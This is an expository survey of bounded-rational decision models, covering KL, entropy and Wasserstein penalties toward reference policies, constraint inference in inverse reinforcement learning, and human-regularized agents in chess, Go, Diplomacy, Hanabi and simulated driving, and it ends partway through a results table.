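The economist Daniel Ellsberg asked people to choose between an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls and another with an unknown mixture of the two. Most people prefer the known urn when drawing red wins, and they still prefer it when drawing blue wins. No single belief about the unknown urn explains both choices, because people would have to believe it was less than half red and also less than half blue.

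Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun (2016) tested the belief penalty in *Decision-Making under Ambiguity Is Modulated by Visual Framing*. Sixteen people chose between a visibly evenly mixed urn and one from which they saw between zero and 100 balls. If they drew the wrong colour, they had to push a handle against more resistance. When they saw no balls from the second urn, 13 of the 16 preferred the first. This preference weakened as they saw more balls, in equal numbers of each colour. A negative β predicts both results. The belief-penalty model fitted the data better than expected utility. For the urns, it also fitted clearly better than a version of an established model in which people consider several prior beliefs and act on the worst or the best of them.

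The same people then chose which of two targets to aim at, one of them partly hidden. The researchers set the sizes so that the chances of hitting either target were equal on average. Of the 16 people, 13 preferred the fully hidden target to the visible one, and 11 had switched from avoiding the unknown to seeking it. In a further experiment, people saw the same pictures of targets but a computer drew the outcome, and most still preferred the hidden option. The reversal therefore seems to have been caused by the picture rather than the act of aiming.

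These results support the idea that people's choices depend on how much they know, and that the effect fades with evidence. But the model has to take β as given for each task, and it does not explain why a different picture should reverse β's sign. It also failed when the researchers reversed the payoffs, so that smaller bars were better. People then tended to avoid completely hidden bars but prefer partly hidden ones, and no single β produces both. An observer who measured someone's caution with urns could therefore misjudge even its direction in another task. The experiments can't test whether a reference policy represents caution, because the model assumed people had no default preference between the options.

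### Limits, averages and prices

A constrained Markov decision process adds to the usual states, actions and rewards a cost function c(s,a) and a limit d. The person maximises expected total reward subject to

E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ)] ≤ d.

There can be several costs, each with its own limit. If costs are never negative and d is zero, the limit is hard: the person can never take an action that has a cost. The KL constraint in the earlier examples limits how far someone departs from her usual behaviour, but the cost here need not depend on what is usual. It can be anything, such as the number of times a driver forces someone else to brake.

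Suppose a driver gets stuck behind a lorry every morning. Overtaking before a bend saves two minutes, but an oncoming car might have to brake. On one morning in five he is late, and those two minutes matter as much to him as ten would on an ordinary day. Each time he overtakes there counts as 1 towards a limit. The table compares a hard limit, a limit of once every ten mornings on average, and a penalty equivalent to five ordinary minutes each time.

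| Rule | Ordinary mornings | Late mornings | Effect of tripling what his time is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Never overtakes | Never overtakes | None |
| Average limit of 1 in 10 | Never overtakes | Overtakes on half | None |
| Price of five minutes | Never overtakes | Always overtakes | Overtakes every morning |

On ordinary mornings, these drivers look the same to an observer. On late mornings, the average limit makes the driver save his risky manoeuvres for when they are worth most to him, even though the oncoming driver is in just as much danger. A refusal to endanger anyone requires the hard limit. The average limit also makes his best policy random, although he makes no mistakes. A penalty of exactly ten minutes would leave him indifferent on late mornings and so permit the same behaviour, but not if the value of his time changed.

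### Inferring a limit from behaviour

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) infers hard constraints from people's behaviour. The method starts with a model of the task and its reward that lacks these constraints. It assumes that the probability of a trajectory rises exponentially with its reward, as in the Boltzmann-rational model. Adding a constraint rules out some trajectories and makes the remaining ones more probable. The best constraint is therefore the one that rules out the trajectories with the most total probability, without ruling out any that people actually took.

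For example, suppose the model predicts that 60% of drivers will cut through a hospital car park, but none of ten recorded drivers did. Adding a ban on the short cut to the model makes each of the other journeys 2.5 times as likely, and the ten records together about 9,500 times as likely. If the model had predicted that only 1% of drivers would go that way, a ban would make the records just 1.1 times as likely, and there would be little reason to infer one. The method adds one limit at a time and stops when the next would barely improve the match between predicted and recorded journeys, because otherwise it would ban everything that nobody happened to do.

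An inferred limit does not always reflect caution. In Scobee and Sastry's example, a general model of cars allows speeds of up to 500 km/h. Recordings of a particular car might reveal that its driver obeys a legal limit of 100 km/h, but they might also reveal that its engine cannot accelerate it faster than 4 m/s².

Another test of the method used recordings of 16 volunteers walking across a room. The walkers' reward was first estimated from walks through empty space, and the method then inferred limits from walks around an obstacle. It found the obstacle, but also three limits that did not exist. The test is a useful check, but walks around an object on the floor provide little evidence about limits that people could break but choose not to.

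A driver who never cuts through the car park might be obeying a sign or might just dislike speed bumps. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of rewards and limits can account for the same behaviour. Constraint inference methods therefore usually assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of limits that fits the behaviour. If the assumed reward is wrong, the method can infer a prohibition from what is only a dislike.

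Recent work mostly concerns robots and simulated agents. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) addresses the problem that earlier methods may need many demonstrations, and tests its algorithm on a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) considers tasks with more than one objective. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) deals with cases where examples of unsafe behaviour may be unavailable.

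Some methods infer an average limit instead. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) looks for the policy that earns the most reward without incurring more cost than the expert. Because the true cost is unknown, the method repeatedly picks the cost function that best separates the situations its own policy reaches from those the expert reaches. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, also rely on closeness to the demonstrator, using results that relate a policy's performance to its KL divergence from the demonstrated one. Staying close to the demonstrator is safe only if the demonstrator behaves safely.

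### When usual behaviour is reckless

A driver approaching a wet bend can slow down or keep up her speed. A careful driver's reference policy gives speeding a probability of 10%, and a reckless driver's gives it 90%. Slowing down is the better choice. The table shows how often each driver speeds if she correctly believes that slowing down is better by one unit of reward, and if she wrongly believes that speeding is better by one unit.

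| Reference policy | Choice she believes is better | Speeds at λ = 0.2 | Speeds at λ = 1 | Speeds at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Slowing down | 0.1% | 4% | 8% |
| Careful | Speeding | 94% | 23% | 12% |
| Reckless | Slowing down | 6% | 77% | 88% |
| Reckless | Speeding | 99.9% | 96% | 92% |

A KL penalty represents caution only when the reference policy is safer than what the person would otherwise do. If a usually careful driver misjudges a bend and would take it too fast, a larger penalty weight λ slows her down by keeping her closer to her usual behaviour. If a usually reckless driver correctly judges that she should slow down for the bend, a larger λ makes her drive faster, for the same reason.

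Adding an adversary does not justify interpreting the KL penalty as caution. At λ = 1, the worst case for the reckless driver who judges the bend correctly lowers the value of slowing down by 0.84 and raises the value of speeding by 0.16. The mathematics is still correct, but she is hedging against the possibility that the safe choice is a mistake. This would make sense if having sped round the bend many times were good evidence that it was safe, but it is weak evidence when crashes are rare. If the chance of a crash is one in 10,000 each time, she could speed round it 500 times with a 95% chance of never crashing, and she would learn a lot about the time she saved but almost nothing about the danger.

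Pessimism about the world works better here. Suppose the driver thinks there is a 90% chance that the road surface is sound, which would make speeding worth 1 more than slowing down, and a 10% chance that it is worn, which would make speeding worth 5 less. On average, speeding looks better by 0.4, and with a reckless reference policy and λ = 1, she speeds 93% of the time. If β is −0.5, her doubt about the road makes speeding look worse by 1.14, but because of her reckless default she still speeds 74% of the time.

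A hard speed limit would stop a driver from speeding whatever her default behaviour, provided the limit was not inferred from her own driving. Scobee and Sastry's method can infer a limit only if every demonstration respects it, so one recording of her speeding would prevent it from finding the limit she broke. A method that permits as much violation as the expert commits would accept her usual rate of speeding. An AI agent trained to stay close to her behaviour would have the same problem.

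The human evidence on this case is thin. The urn and target experiments assumed no default, and the people walking round an obstacle had no reckless habit to overcome. Researchers could test this case more directly in a driving simulator. They could measure how fast people usually take a bend, convince them that the bend is dangerous, and then give some of them a distracting second task. If distraction raises λ, distracted habitual speeders should slow down less than undistracted ones, and the task should make much less difference to careful drivers. The result would be hard to interpret if distracted drivers slowed down to allow for their own mistakes, just as the simulated agent allowed for its mistakes by keeping to wide corridors.

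## How the choice of distance changes the predicted behaviour

We have so far used KL divergence to measure how far a driver departs from her usual speeds, but a modeller could choose another measure. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) describes decision-making as moving pieces of probability from one option to another, starting from the reference policy, and allows many cost functions for these moves. These cost functions predict the same behaviour at the extremes, where people either keep to the reference policy or pick the best option, but different behaviour in between.

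Suppose the speed limit on a driver's road has just risen from 60 to 70 miles per hour. Under the old limit she drove at 40 on 10% of days, at 50 on 80%, at 60 on 10%, and never at 70. These proportions are her reference policy. Taking account of time, fuel and noise, she now values 40 at −1, 50 at 0, 60 at 1 and 70 at 1.5. The table shows her best policy under different penalties, with λ = 1 for entropy and both KL divergences.

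| Penalty | 40 mph | 50 mph | 60 mph | 70 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (the reference) | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0 |
| Entropy | 4% | 12% | 32% | 52% |
| KL(π‖ρ) | 3% | 72% | 25% | 0 |
| KL(ρ‖π) | 4% | 53% | 20% | 23% |
| Wasserstein, 0.8 per step | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Wasserstein, 1.2 per step | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0 |

Entropy measures how spread out a policy is. Penalising low entropy gives the Boltzmann-rational model, which ignores the driver's past behaviour and predicts that she will usually drive at 70.

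Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn the reference policy into the new one, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Here distance is measured in steps of 10 mph. The probability at each speed moves to whichever speed has the highest value after subtracting the penalty for getting there. At a penalty of 0.8 per step, moving from 50 to 60 mph gains 1 and loses 0.8, but going on to 70 would gain only another 0.5 for the same penalty, so all the probability ends up at 60. At 1.2 per step, none of it moves.

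### The direction of the divergence

If the driver goes at 70 on one day in a hundred and otherwise keeps her old proportions, KL(π‖ρ) is infinite. KL(ρ‖π), which averages using the reference policy's probabilities, is 0.01 nats, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.02 steps. If she instead gives up driving at 40 and keeps the other speeds in their old proportions, KL(ρ‖π) is infinite, KL(π‖ρ) is 0.11 nats, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.11 steps.

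KL(π‖ρ) penalises a policy π for taking actions that the reference ρ never takes, while KL(ρ‖π) penalises it for dropping actions that ρ does take. Behavioural cloning minimises KL(ρ‖π) with recorded human behaviour as ρ, so the loss is infinite if π gives zero probability to something that people did.

The best policy under a KL(ρ‖π) penalty is

π(a) = λρ(a) / (m − Q(a))

for every action the reference uses, where m is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If an action the reference never uses is valuable enough, m equals its value and it takes whatever probability is left over. In the example, m is 1.5. The three old speeds take 0.1/2.5 + 0.8/1.5 + 0.1/0.5 = 0.77, which leaves 0.23 for 70.

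This penalty could describe someone who keeps reverting to old habits. If the stakes rose tenfold, she would still drive at 50 on 5% of days, compared with 0.04% under KL(π‖ρ), because the probability of an old speed falls in inverse proportion to the stakes instead of exponentially.

### Near and far actions

KL divergence depends on the probabilities of the speeds, not on how far apart the speeds are. Suppose another driver's reference policy gives 40 a probability of 10%, 50 a probability of 88%, and 60 and 70 a probability of 1% each. Switching completely to either 60 or 70 has a divergence of 4.6 nats. In steps of 10, the Wasserstein distance is 1.1 for 60 and 2.1 for 70. If 60 and 70 were equally valuable, a KL-penalised driver would choose them equally often, while a driver with a Wasserstein penalty would have no reason to go past 60.

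A smooth reference policy can bring nearness back in. If the reference and the actual policy are both bell curves with standard deviation σ, KL divergence is

(difference in means)² / 2σ².

If a driver's speed usually has a standard deviation of 5 mph, raising her average by 10 mph produces a KL divergence of 2 nats, and raising it by 20 mph produces 8. If her standard deviation were 10 mph, both figures would be a quarter as large, because KL divergence measures a change relative to her usual variability. The Wasserstein distance would be 10 or 20 mph in both cases. KL is the better choice if people who vary their behaviour more also find it easier to change.

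### Duplicated options

The economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's theory of choice in 1960. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) explains his objection with the usual example of buses. A traveller is indifferent between a car and a blue bus, so she takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a red bus that differs from the blue one only in colour. She should still take the car half the time, but the Boltzmann-rational model gives each of the three options a probability of one third.

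In the speed example, suppose the modeller records driving at 70 as two options, one for each lane, although the driver doesn't care which lane she uses. Under the entropy penalty, the probability that she drives at 70 rises from 52% to 69%.

Evans and Prokopenko suggest that a non-uniform reference policy avoids the problem, but this works only if the bus's reference probability is split between the two colours when the second bus is added. In the KL formula, each option's probability is proportional to ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ). If the bus's reference probability of 0.5 is split into 0.25 for each colour, the two buses together have the same weight as the original bus, and the car stays at 50%. If the reference probability is instead one third for each option, the car still falls to 33%. Pitis points out that the KL formula still obeys Luce's axiom, with each option's value weighted by its reference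 probability, so the formula can't make the split itself.

KL(ρ‖π) also passes Debreu's test if the reference splits one bus's probability between the two buses, and fails it if the reference treats the red bus as a wholly new option. So does Wasserstein distance, provided that the distance between the two buses is zero. The result therefore depends on the reference policy rather than on which of these penalties is used. In Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, the reference reflects prior beliefs, so a traveller who believes that the buses are the same will divide one bus's probability between them without the modeller having to specify the split.

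Another remedy is to group similar options. Pitis describes the nested logit model, in which a person chooses a group and then an option within it. A parameter between 0 and 1 controls how much a duplicate adds to its group's appeal. At 1 the car's probability is 33%, at one half it is 41%, and near 0 it is almost 50%. The modeller still has to decide which options belong together. This is harder when the options are whole trajectories, as in *LESS is More* (2020), which considers robots that predict human movement. A driver could overtake a lorry in countless nearly identical ways, and a model that counts them separately will overestimate how often she overtakes.

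### The Wasserstein proposal

*Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (Evans, Ardon and Ganesh, 2025) proposes the Wasserstein penalty for people choosing among ordered actions. The paper illustrates it with existing data from a public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, four players received 40 tokens each and decided how many to put in a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. Each token therefore returned only 0.4 tokens to the person who gave it, so a player who cared only about their own earnings would give nothing.

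Contributions drifted towards zero over the rounds, but most changes from one round to the next were smaller than five tokens, and increases were about as common as decreases. Gradual learning of the selfish strategy would not explain the increases. Contributions also clustered at round numbers such as 5 and 10.

Evans and colleagues took each player's policy to be the average of their contributions so far, and measured its distance from a uniform policy, the player's policy in the previous round, and a policy that always gives nothing. Entropy is the same for all three reference policies. KL divergence was generally infinite for the last two, so they also tried a modified version that gives every unused action a small probability, but this still grew very large in the early rounds. The Wasserstein distance stayed moderate throughout.

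If a player gives 20 tokens in the first round and 21 in the second, their policy moves from certainty of 20 to an even split between 20 and 21. The Wasserstein distance between the two policies is half a token, but the KL divergence from the previous policy is infinite. If the previous policy instead gave each unused action a probability of one in a million, the divergence would be 6.2 nats, whether the player gave 21 or 40 tokens in the second round. The Wasserstein distance for the jump to 40 is ten tokens.

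This makes the Wasserstein distance easier to work with, but does not yet show that it describes people better. Evans and colleagues did not train agents with the penalty or compare how well the different penalties predict players' next contributions. Using averages also makes policies look stable. If a player gave nothing for ten rounds and then all 40 tokens in round 11, their average policy would move by only 3.6 tokens.

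The modeller also has to choose the distances. Evans and colleagues suggest making some steps longer, for instance where moving from a negative to a positive action requires the person to see the decision differently. This could be realistic, but it gives the modeller another way to fit almost any data.

### Markets with differently bounded people

KL penalties have predicted new data better. In *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Evans and Ganesh (2024) simulated markets in which each agent has its own penalty weight λ, drawn from a bell curve. A single neural network learned to act for every agent, with that agent's λ as an input. Evans and Ganesh fitted only the mean and spread of the bell curve to human data, then tested the predictions on held-out data.

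In one laboratory market, two retailers each had demand for 50 units, but their supplier had only 90 and divided them in proportion to what the retailers requested. The rational strategy is to ask for the maximum, 100, because asking for less gets a smaller share. The 30 students in the experiment most often asked for 60 to 80. The table gives the errors for this market and the others, where firms chose how much to produce or producers forecast a price.

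| Market | Rational solution | Ordinary reinforcement learning | KL-penalised agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Two firms | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Three firms | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Price forecasts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The improvement is large in the first three markets, and the best fit always included some penalty and some variation between agents. But the competing models had no parameters fitted to human behaviour, and none used a different distance. The results show that people are boundedly rational and probably differ in how bounded they are, but they don't show that KL divergence is the right measure.

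In the production markets, Evans and Ganesh used a uniform reference policy, which made the penalty equivalent to entropy. The model missed peaks in the data at round quantities. With two firms, the rational quantity was 20, but people also chose 15 and 25 unusually often. A reference policy that favoured multiples of five captured these peaks, although Evans and Ganesh added it after seeing the data and left it out of the comparison. A Wasserstein penalty would need a similar reference policy, because 15 and 25 are both further from 20 than 19 is.

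### When the reference policy is too sure of itself

The reference's variability sets the size of the KL penalty, so a bad estimate of variability can do a lot of damage. Suppose a driver's speeds average 60 with a standard deviation of 5, and her reference policy has an average of 50. The full formula for KL(π‖ρ) between two bell curves is

log(σ_ρ/σ_π) + [σ_π² + (μ_π − μ_ρ)²] / 2σ_ρ² − ½,

where μ is each policy's mean and σ its standard deviation. With σ_ρ at 5 the divergence is 2 nats. With σ_ρ at 1 it is 60, and with σ_ρ at 0.1 it is about 6,200. The Wasserstein distance is about 10 mph in all three cases.

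Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that this happens to reference policies cloned from small numbers of demonstrations. A neural network learns to predict the expert's average action in each situation and how much the expert varies. In unfamiliar situations, its predicted variation shrank almost to zero, when it should have been large because the network had no evidence about what the expert would do. The KL penalty for departing from the network's predictions was therefore strongest in the situations where those predictions were worst.

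To confirm the cause, Rudner and colleagues gave agents a reference policy whose average actions earned 60% of the best possible performance, and changed only its variance. As the variance fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the KL penalty grew extremely large and learning became unstable or failed.

Setting a minimum variance keeps the penalty finite, but the reference's variance is still as low in unfamiliar situations as in familiar ones. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. They tested it on a simulated hand learning to open a door from 25 demonstrations. When the average actions were identical, agents using the Gaussian process's variance succeeded nearly every time, while agents using neural-network variances that already had a minimum succeeded at most 20% of the time.

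Switching to a Wasserstein penalty would stop the explosion but still pull the agent towards uninformed guesses. These experiments used simulated bodies, but someone modelling people could make the same mistake. A clone trained only on a driver's fair-weather journeys might predict her speed in snow with almost no uncertainty, and any other speed would then count as a huge mental effort in the model.

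### Which distance for which limit

KL(π‖ρ) is the natural choice when the limit is on retrieving or selecting separate responses, such as which key goes with an image, because no key is nearer to the right one than any other. Wasserstein distance suits quantities that people adjust from a starting point, such as a speed or a contribution, and KL(ρ‖π) suits cases where people slip back into old behaviour. Entropy is reasonable for someone without a default, if the list of options contains no near-duplicates. These recommendations rest mostly on the mathematics, because neither the public goods data nor the market experiments were used to compare how well the penalties predict the same people's choices.

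Choices in a single setting are unlikely to show which distance best describes people's behaviour. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a given set of prior beliefs, rational inattention with a suitable information cost can reproduce the choices of any model in which people maximise value plus random noise. An experimenter therefore needs to change the payoffs or the options and see how each person responds.

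Small differences in reward would separate KL from Wasserstein most clearly. If 60 became worth 0.1 more than 50, a KL-penalised driver at λ = 1 would raise her odds of choosing 60 over 50 by 11%. A driver with a Wasserstein penalty above 0.1 per step would change nothing until the gain exceeded the penalty. But if drivers' penalties were spread evenly between 0 and 2, the proportion moving up from 50 would rise smoothly from 5% to 50% as the gain rose from 0.1 to 1, and the group average could look like KL. The experimenter would need many choices from each driver to see whether individuals changed gradually or all at once.

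## Predicting and matching human play and driving

Chess websites and cars fitted with sensors record far more human decisions than any laboratory. Behavioural cloning can predict many of these decisions, but the clone often plays worse than the people it learned from. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in Maia, a series of neural networks that imitate chess players of different strengths. The strongest version learned from good amateurs, rated 1900 to 1999, but plays below their level except in "bullet" games, where players have little time to think. Clones of master-level Go players had likewise reached only a middling expert level on online servers.

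A behaviour-cloned model learns which moves people make in similar positions, but it does not work out what will happen next, so it does not capture the reasons for moves that people plan far ahead. When the people it imitates are weak players, however, the model can play better than they do. The weakest Maia chess model does so because averaging over many players removes the mistakes peculiar to each.

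An agent that finds an equilibrium through self-play will not lose on average in a balanced two-player zero-sum game, whoever it faces. There is no such guarantee when players have to share conventions. For example, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that agents left to invent a language would almost certainly not invent English.

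The same thing happens in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight for control of Europe and can seldom win without cooperating. An agent called DORA, trained without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version. In the full game it played very well with copies of itself but poorly with anyone else.

### Removing blunders and keeping conventions

A KL penalty towards a cloned policy could help with both problems. Suppose a chess clone gives probability 0.50 to a tempting capture that loses a piece three moves later, 0.45 to a sound and natural move, and 0.05 to an equally sound but odd-looking move. If the sound moves are worth 1 and the capture 0, then at λ = 0.5 the KL-penalised policy plays the capture 12% of the time, the natural move 79% and the odd move 9%. This removes most of the blunders but keeps the human ratio of nine to one between the two sound moves. Maximising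 reward alone would not favour either of them.

Conventions are harder, because the value of following one depends on what the other player does. Take the bridge that is wide enough for one car, and suppose that 90% of human drivers expect the uphill car to wait. Two drivers each earn 1 if they follow the same rule and 0 if they don't. If an agent's partner follows the human rule with probability p, that rule is worth p and the opposite rule is worth 1 − p. Two copies of a KL-penalised agent therefore settle at a p that satisfies

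p / (1 − p) = 9 exp((2p − 1)/λ).

At λ = 0.5 there is only one solution, in which the agents follow the human rule 98% of the time. They follow it more consistently than people do, because each gains from being predictable to the other.

But if λ is below about 0.18, the agents can also settle on the opposite rule. At λ = 0.1, they could follow the human rule as rarely as once in 2,500 meetings. Each would incur a penalty of 0.23 for this, but neither could do better by changing alone. A weak penalty therefore does not guarantee that the agents adopt the human rule, and which rule they settle on can depend on where training starts.

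Training an agent from a cloned policy without penalising departures from it does not seem to be enough in practice to keep the agent's behaviour human-like. Bakhtin and colleagues trained one Diplomacy agent by self-play from a cloned policy without such a penalty, and its predictions of human moves got worse as training went on.

### A penalty hidden in tree search

Many programs that play chess and Go use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible continuations of the game and concentrates on the promising ones. At each step of a simulated continuation, it tries the action with the highest value of

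Q(s,a) + c ρ(a|s) √(Σ N(s,b)) / (N(s,a) + 1).

N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried action a in state s, and the sum is the total number of tries across all actions in s. The second term is a bonus for actions to which the reference policy gives high probability. An action's bonus shrinks as the search tries it, so a likely move that keeps turning out badly loses its advantage. The program then chooses its real move with probability proportional to the number of times the search tried it.

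In 2020 Grill and colleagues showed that tree search, through these proportions, approximately maximises expected value minus a KL penalty that grows with c. In programs such as AlphaZero, the reference policy comes from self-play and serves only to guide the search. Jacob and colleagues instead used a policy cloned from human play as the reference and chose c to keep the result human-like. They call the wider approach piKL.

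The chess experiments used three Maia networks, each trained on about 10 million games. The Go experiments used a network trained for the study on about 73,000 professional games played up to 2014 and tested on games from 2015 and 2016. The table shows how often each method's most likely move matched the move the person played, with 50 simulated continuations per move.

| Players | Clone alone | Search, c = 5 | Search, c = 2 | Search, c = 0.5 |
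|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

With a suitable c, search improves prediction for all four groups, but it makes prediction worse if c is too small. The gain for players rated 1100 is only slightly larger than the standard error of about 0.1 points, so most of the evidence comes from the stronger players. The best c is also lower for stronger players, as we would expect if they are more willing to abandon a natural move when they see that it fails.

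These gains in prediction are small, but the search agents were also considerably stronger, winning more than 85% of their games against the clone without search. Most values of c that Jacob and colleagues tried improved both prediction and strength. This suggests that search could bring an agent closer to the level of the people it imitates, though Jacob and colleagues did not play the agents against people to confirm this.

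### Equilibria between players with defaults

This kind of tree search does not work in Diplomacy, where all players write their orders secretly and reveal them together. A player's best orders depend on what everyone else is ordering, and a predictable player is easy to exploit. A program therefore needs to find policies for all seven players such that each policy is a good response to the others.

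A standard method for this is called Hedge. It plays the turn over and over in simulation, records how well each action would have done against the other players' choices, and shifts probability towards the better ones. Jacob and colleagues added a reference policy to make piKL-Hedge. In the notation of Bakhtin and colleagues, a player's policy at each round of simulation is

π(a) ∝ exp{[Q(a) + λ log ρ(a)] / (κ + λ)},

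where Q(a) is the average reward that action a would have earned so far and κ is a number that shrinks with each round. Early on, κ keeps the policy from reacting too strongly to a few simulated results. As κ approaches zero, the expression becomes ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), the same formula as for the commuter.

Unlike in the commuter's problem, Q now depends on the other players, who are adjusting their own policies in the same way. The method searches for an equilibrium in which each player's policy is the best trade-off between reward and penalty, given what the others do. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average policies also come close to an ordinary equilibrium, with an error that grows in proportion to λ.

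If every reference policy is uniform, the result is a quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. It extends the Boltzmann-rational model to several people, each of whom takes the others' mistakes into account. In the bridge example with λ = 0.5, both drivers choose a rule at random in this equilibrium, so they clash half the time. With the human reference policy and the same λ, they clash about 3% of the time. The uniform reference has no information about which rule people use, and at this λ the drivers don't respond to rewards strongly enough to settle on a rule without it.

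Jacob and colleagues tested piKL-Hedge on no-press Diplomacy, in which players cannot talk to each other. On each turn, the agent considered up to 30 likely sets of orders per player and used a second network to evaluate the resulting positions. With λ = 0.1, it predicted the orders in 226 human games about as accurately as the clone. Against six copies of the clone, it scored 1.4 times as much as another copy would have.

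With λ = 0.001, the agent scored about 5% higher than search with no penalty and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately. So a little regularisation made the agent more human-like and also stronger, at least among opponents that resembled people. Unlike in chess and Go, the agent did not clearly predict people better than the clone at any value of λ.

### A cautious model of others and a bold player

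An agent that predicts people well may not be the best partner or opponent for them. If people make mistakes under time pressure, the agent should predict those mistakes without repeating them. Diplodocus, the Diplomacy agent of Bakhtin and colleagues, uses different values of λ to predict other players and to choose its own moves.

The agent treats the other players as a population of types. In each round of its search, it draws every player's λ from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1. A player stays close to the cloned human policy at λ = 0.1 and mostly plays for reward at λ = 0.0001. The search finds policies that suit this mixture. The agent itself then plays the policy for λ = 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it uses higher values so that its openings are varied and look more like human ones.

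The mixture also reduces a problem with the simpler method of training an agent to do as well as possible against a fixed clone. The clone sometimes blunders where a person would not, and the agent can learn to rely on those blunders. Players with a low λ avoid them, so an agent that has to do well against every type gains less from setting crude traps.

The researchers then entered four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, whose skill ranged from beginner to expert. Each game had one agent and six people, and nobody knew which player was the agent. The organisers paid the human players by the hour so that the players had no financial reason to collude. An equal split among the seven players would give each 14.3% of the score.

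| Agent | Training | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalised self-play, λ of 0.01 and 0.1 | 27% | 4 points |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalised self-play, λ of 0.0001 and 0.1 | 26% | 4 points |
| BRBot | Best response to a clone | 23% | 4 points |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 3 points |

The two Diplodocus agents had the highest average scores of all players with more than two games. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the error margins are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. Diplodocus-High leads BRBot by four points, with a standard error of nearly six. Its 14-point lead over DORA has a standard error of five, so that lead is much harder to attribute to chance.

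The tournament is therefore good evidence that an agent needs human data to do well with people in this game, but weak evidence that it needs a KL penalty, since BRBot used human data too. Most of the evidence for the penalty comes from games among a varied set of artificial agents, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28% and BRBot scored 18%, each with a standard error of one point. Three expert players who reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent was which also picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest. All three chose one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

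### Playing cards with strangers

Hanabi tests cooperation more directly, because the players win or lose together. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own and must rely on a limited number of hints. A hint can convey more than its literal meaning if the players share a convention, but without one it can lead to a serious mistake.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, used the penalty at three stages. They first improved a cloned policy through search, using several values of λ to represent players of different skill. The clone averaged 19.7 points out of 25 when paired with itself, and the improved model averaged 21.8 at λ = 10 and 22.7 at λ = 1. They then trained a partner for this model with a smaller penalty, which mostly settles choices between moves of nearly equal value. During real games, the partner searched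 ahead, again with the penalty, to avoid serious mistakes in situations it had not met in training.

The last stage matters because people do not behave exactly like the model. An agent trained with one fixed artificial partner can learn to give a strange hint that happens to make that partner play better. A human partner given the same hint may be confused and do something the agent has no good response to. The penalty keeps the agent's hints closer to the ones people give.

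Hu and colleagues tested the finished agent with live human partners. It outperformed human experts when both played with strangers of mixed ability. Experts also played repeatedly with it and with an agent trained as a best response to a clone, and they did better with the penalised agent. This comparison is more direct evidence for the penalty than the Diplomacy tournament, because both agents had learned from human data. But the penalised agent also had a better model of its partners and searched during play, so the result does not isolate the penalty's contribution.

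Experiments like this are expensive, so researchers often use artificial stand-ins for people. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), a standard Hanabi test, provides stand-ins that everyone can use, and reports that they play better than agents trained only by imitation while remaining human-like. Researchers can use them to compare methods fairly, but an agent that coordinates well with them might still confuse a person who plays differently.

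### Half an hour of driving

Driving combines both problems, with higher stakes. Policies cloned from human driving crash too often when their own steering determines the situations they face next. Self-play agents, which drive only among copies of themselves, can learn to pass much closer to other cars than human reactions allow.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained simulated drivers by self-play with a small penalty for departing from a policy trained to imitate human drivers. That policy had learned from only 200 recorded nine-second scenes, or 30 minutes of driving. The simulated drivers received a reward of 1 for reaching their destination and nothing otherwise, so anything else they learned about human driving had to come from the penalty.

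The researchers tested each policy in 10,000 unfamiliar scenes, first among copies of itself and then as the only artificial driver among replays of recorded human drivers.

| Policy | Collisions among copies | Collisions among recorded drivers | Destinations reached among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |
| Self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
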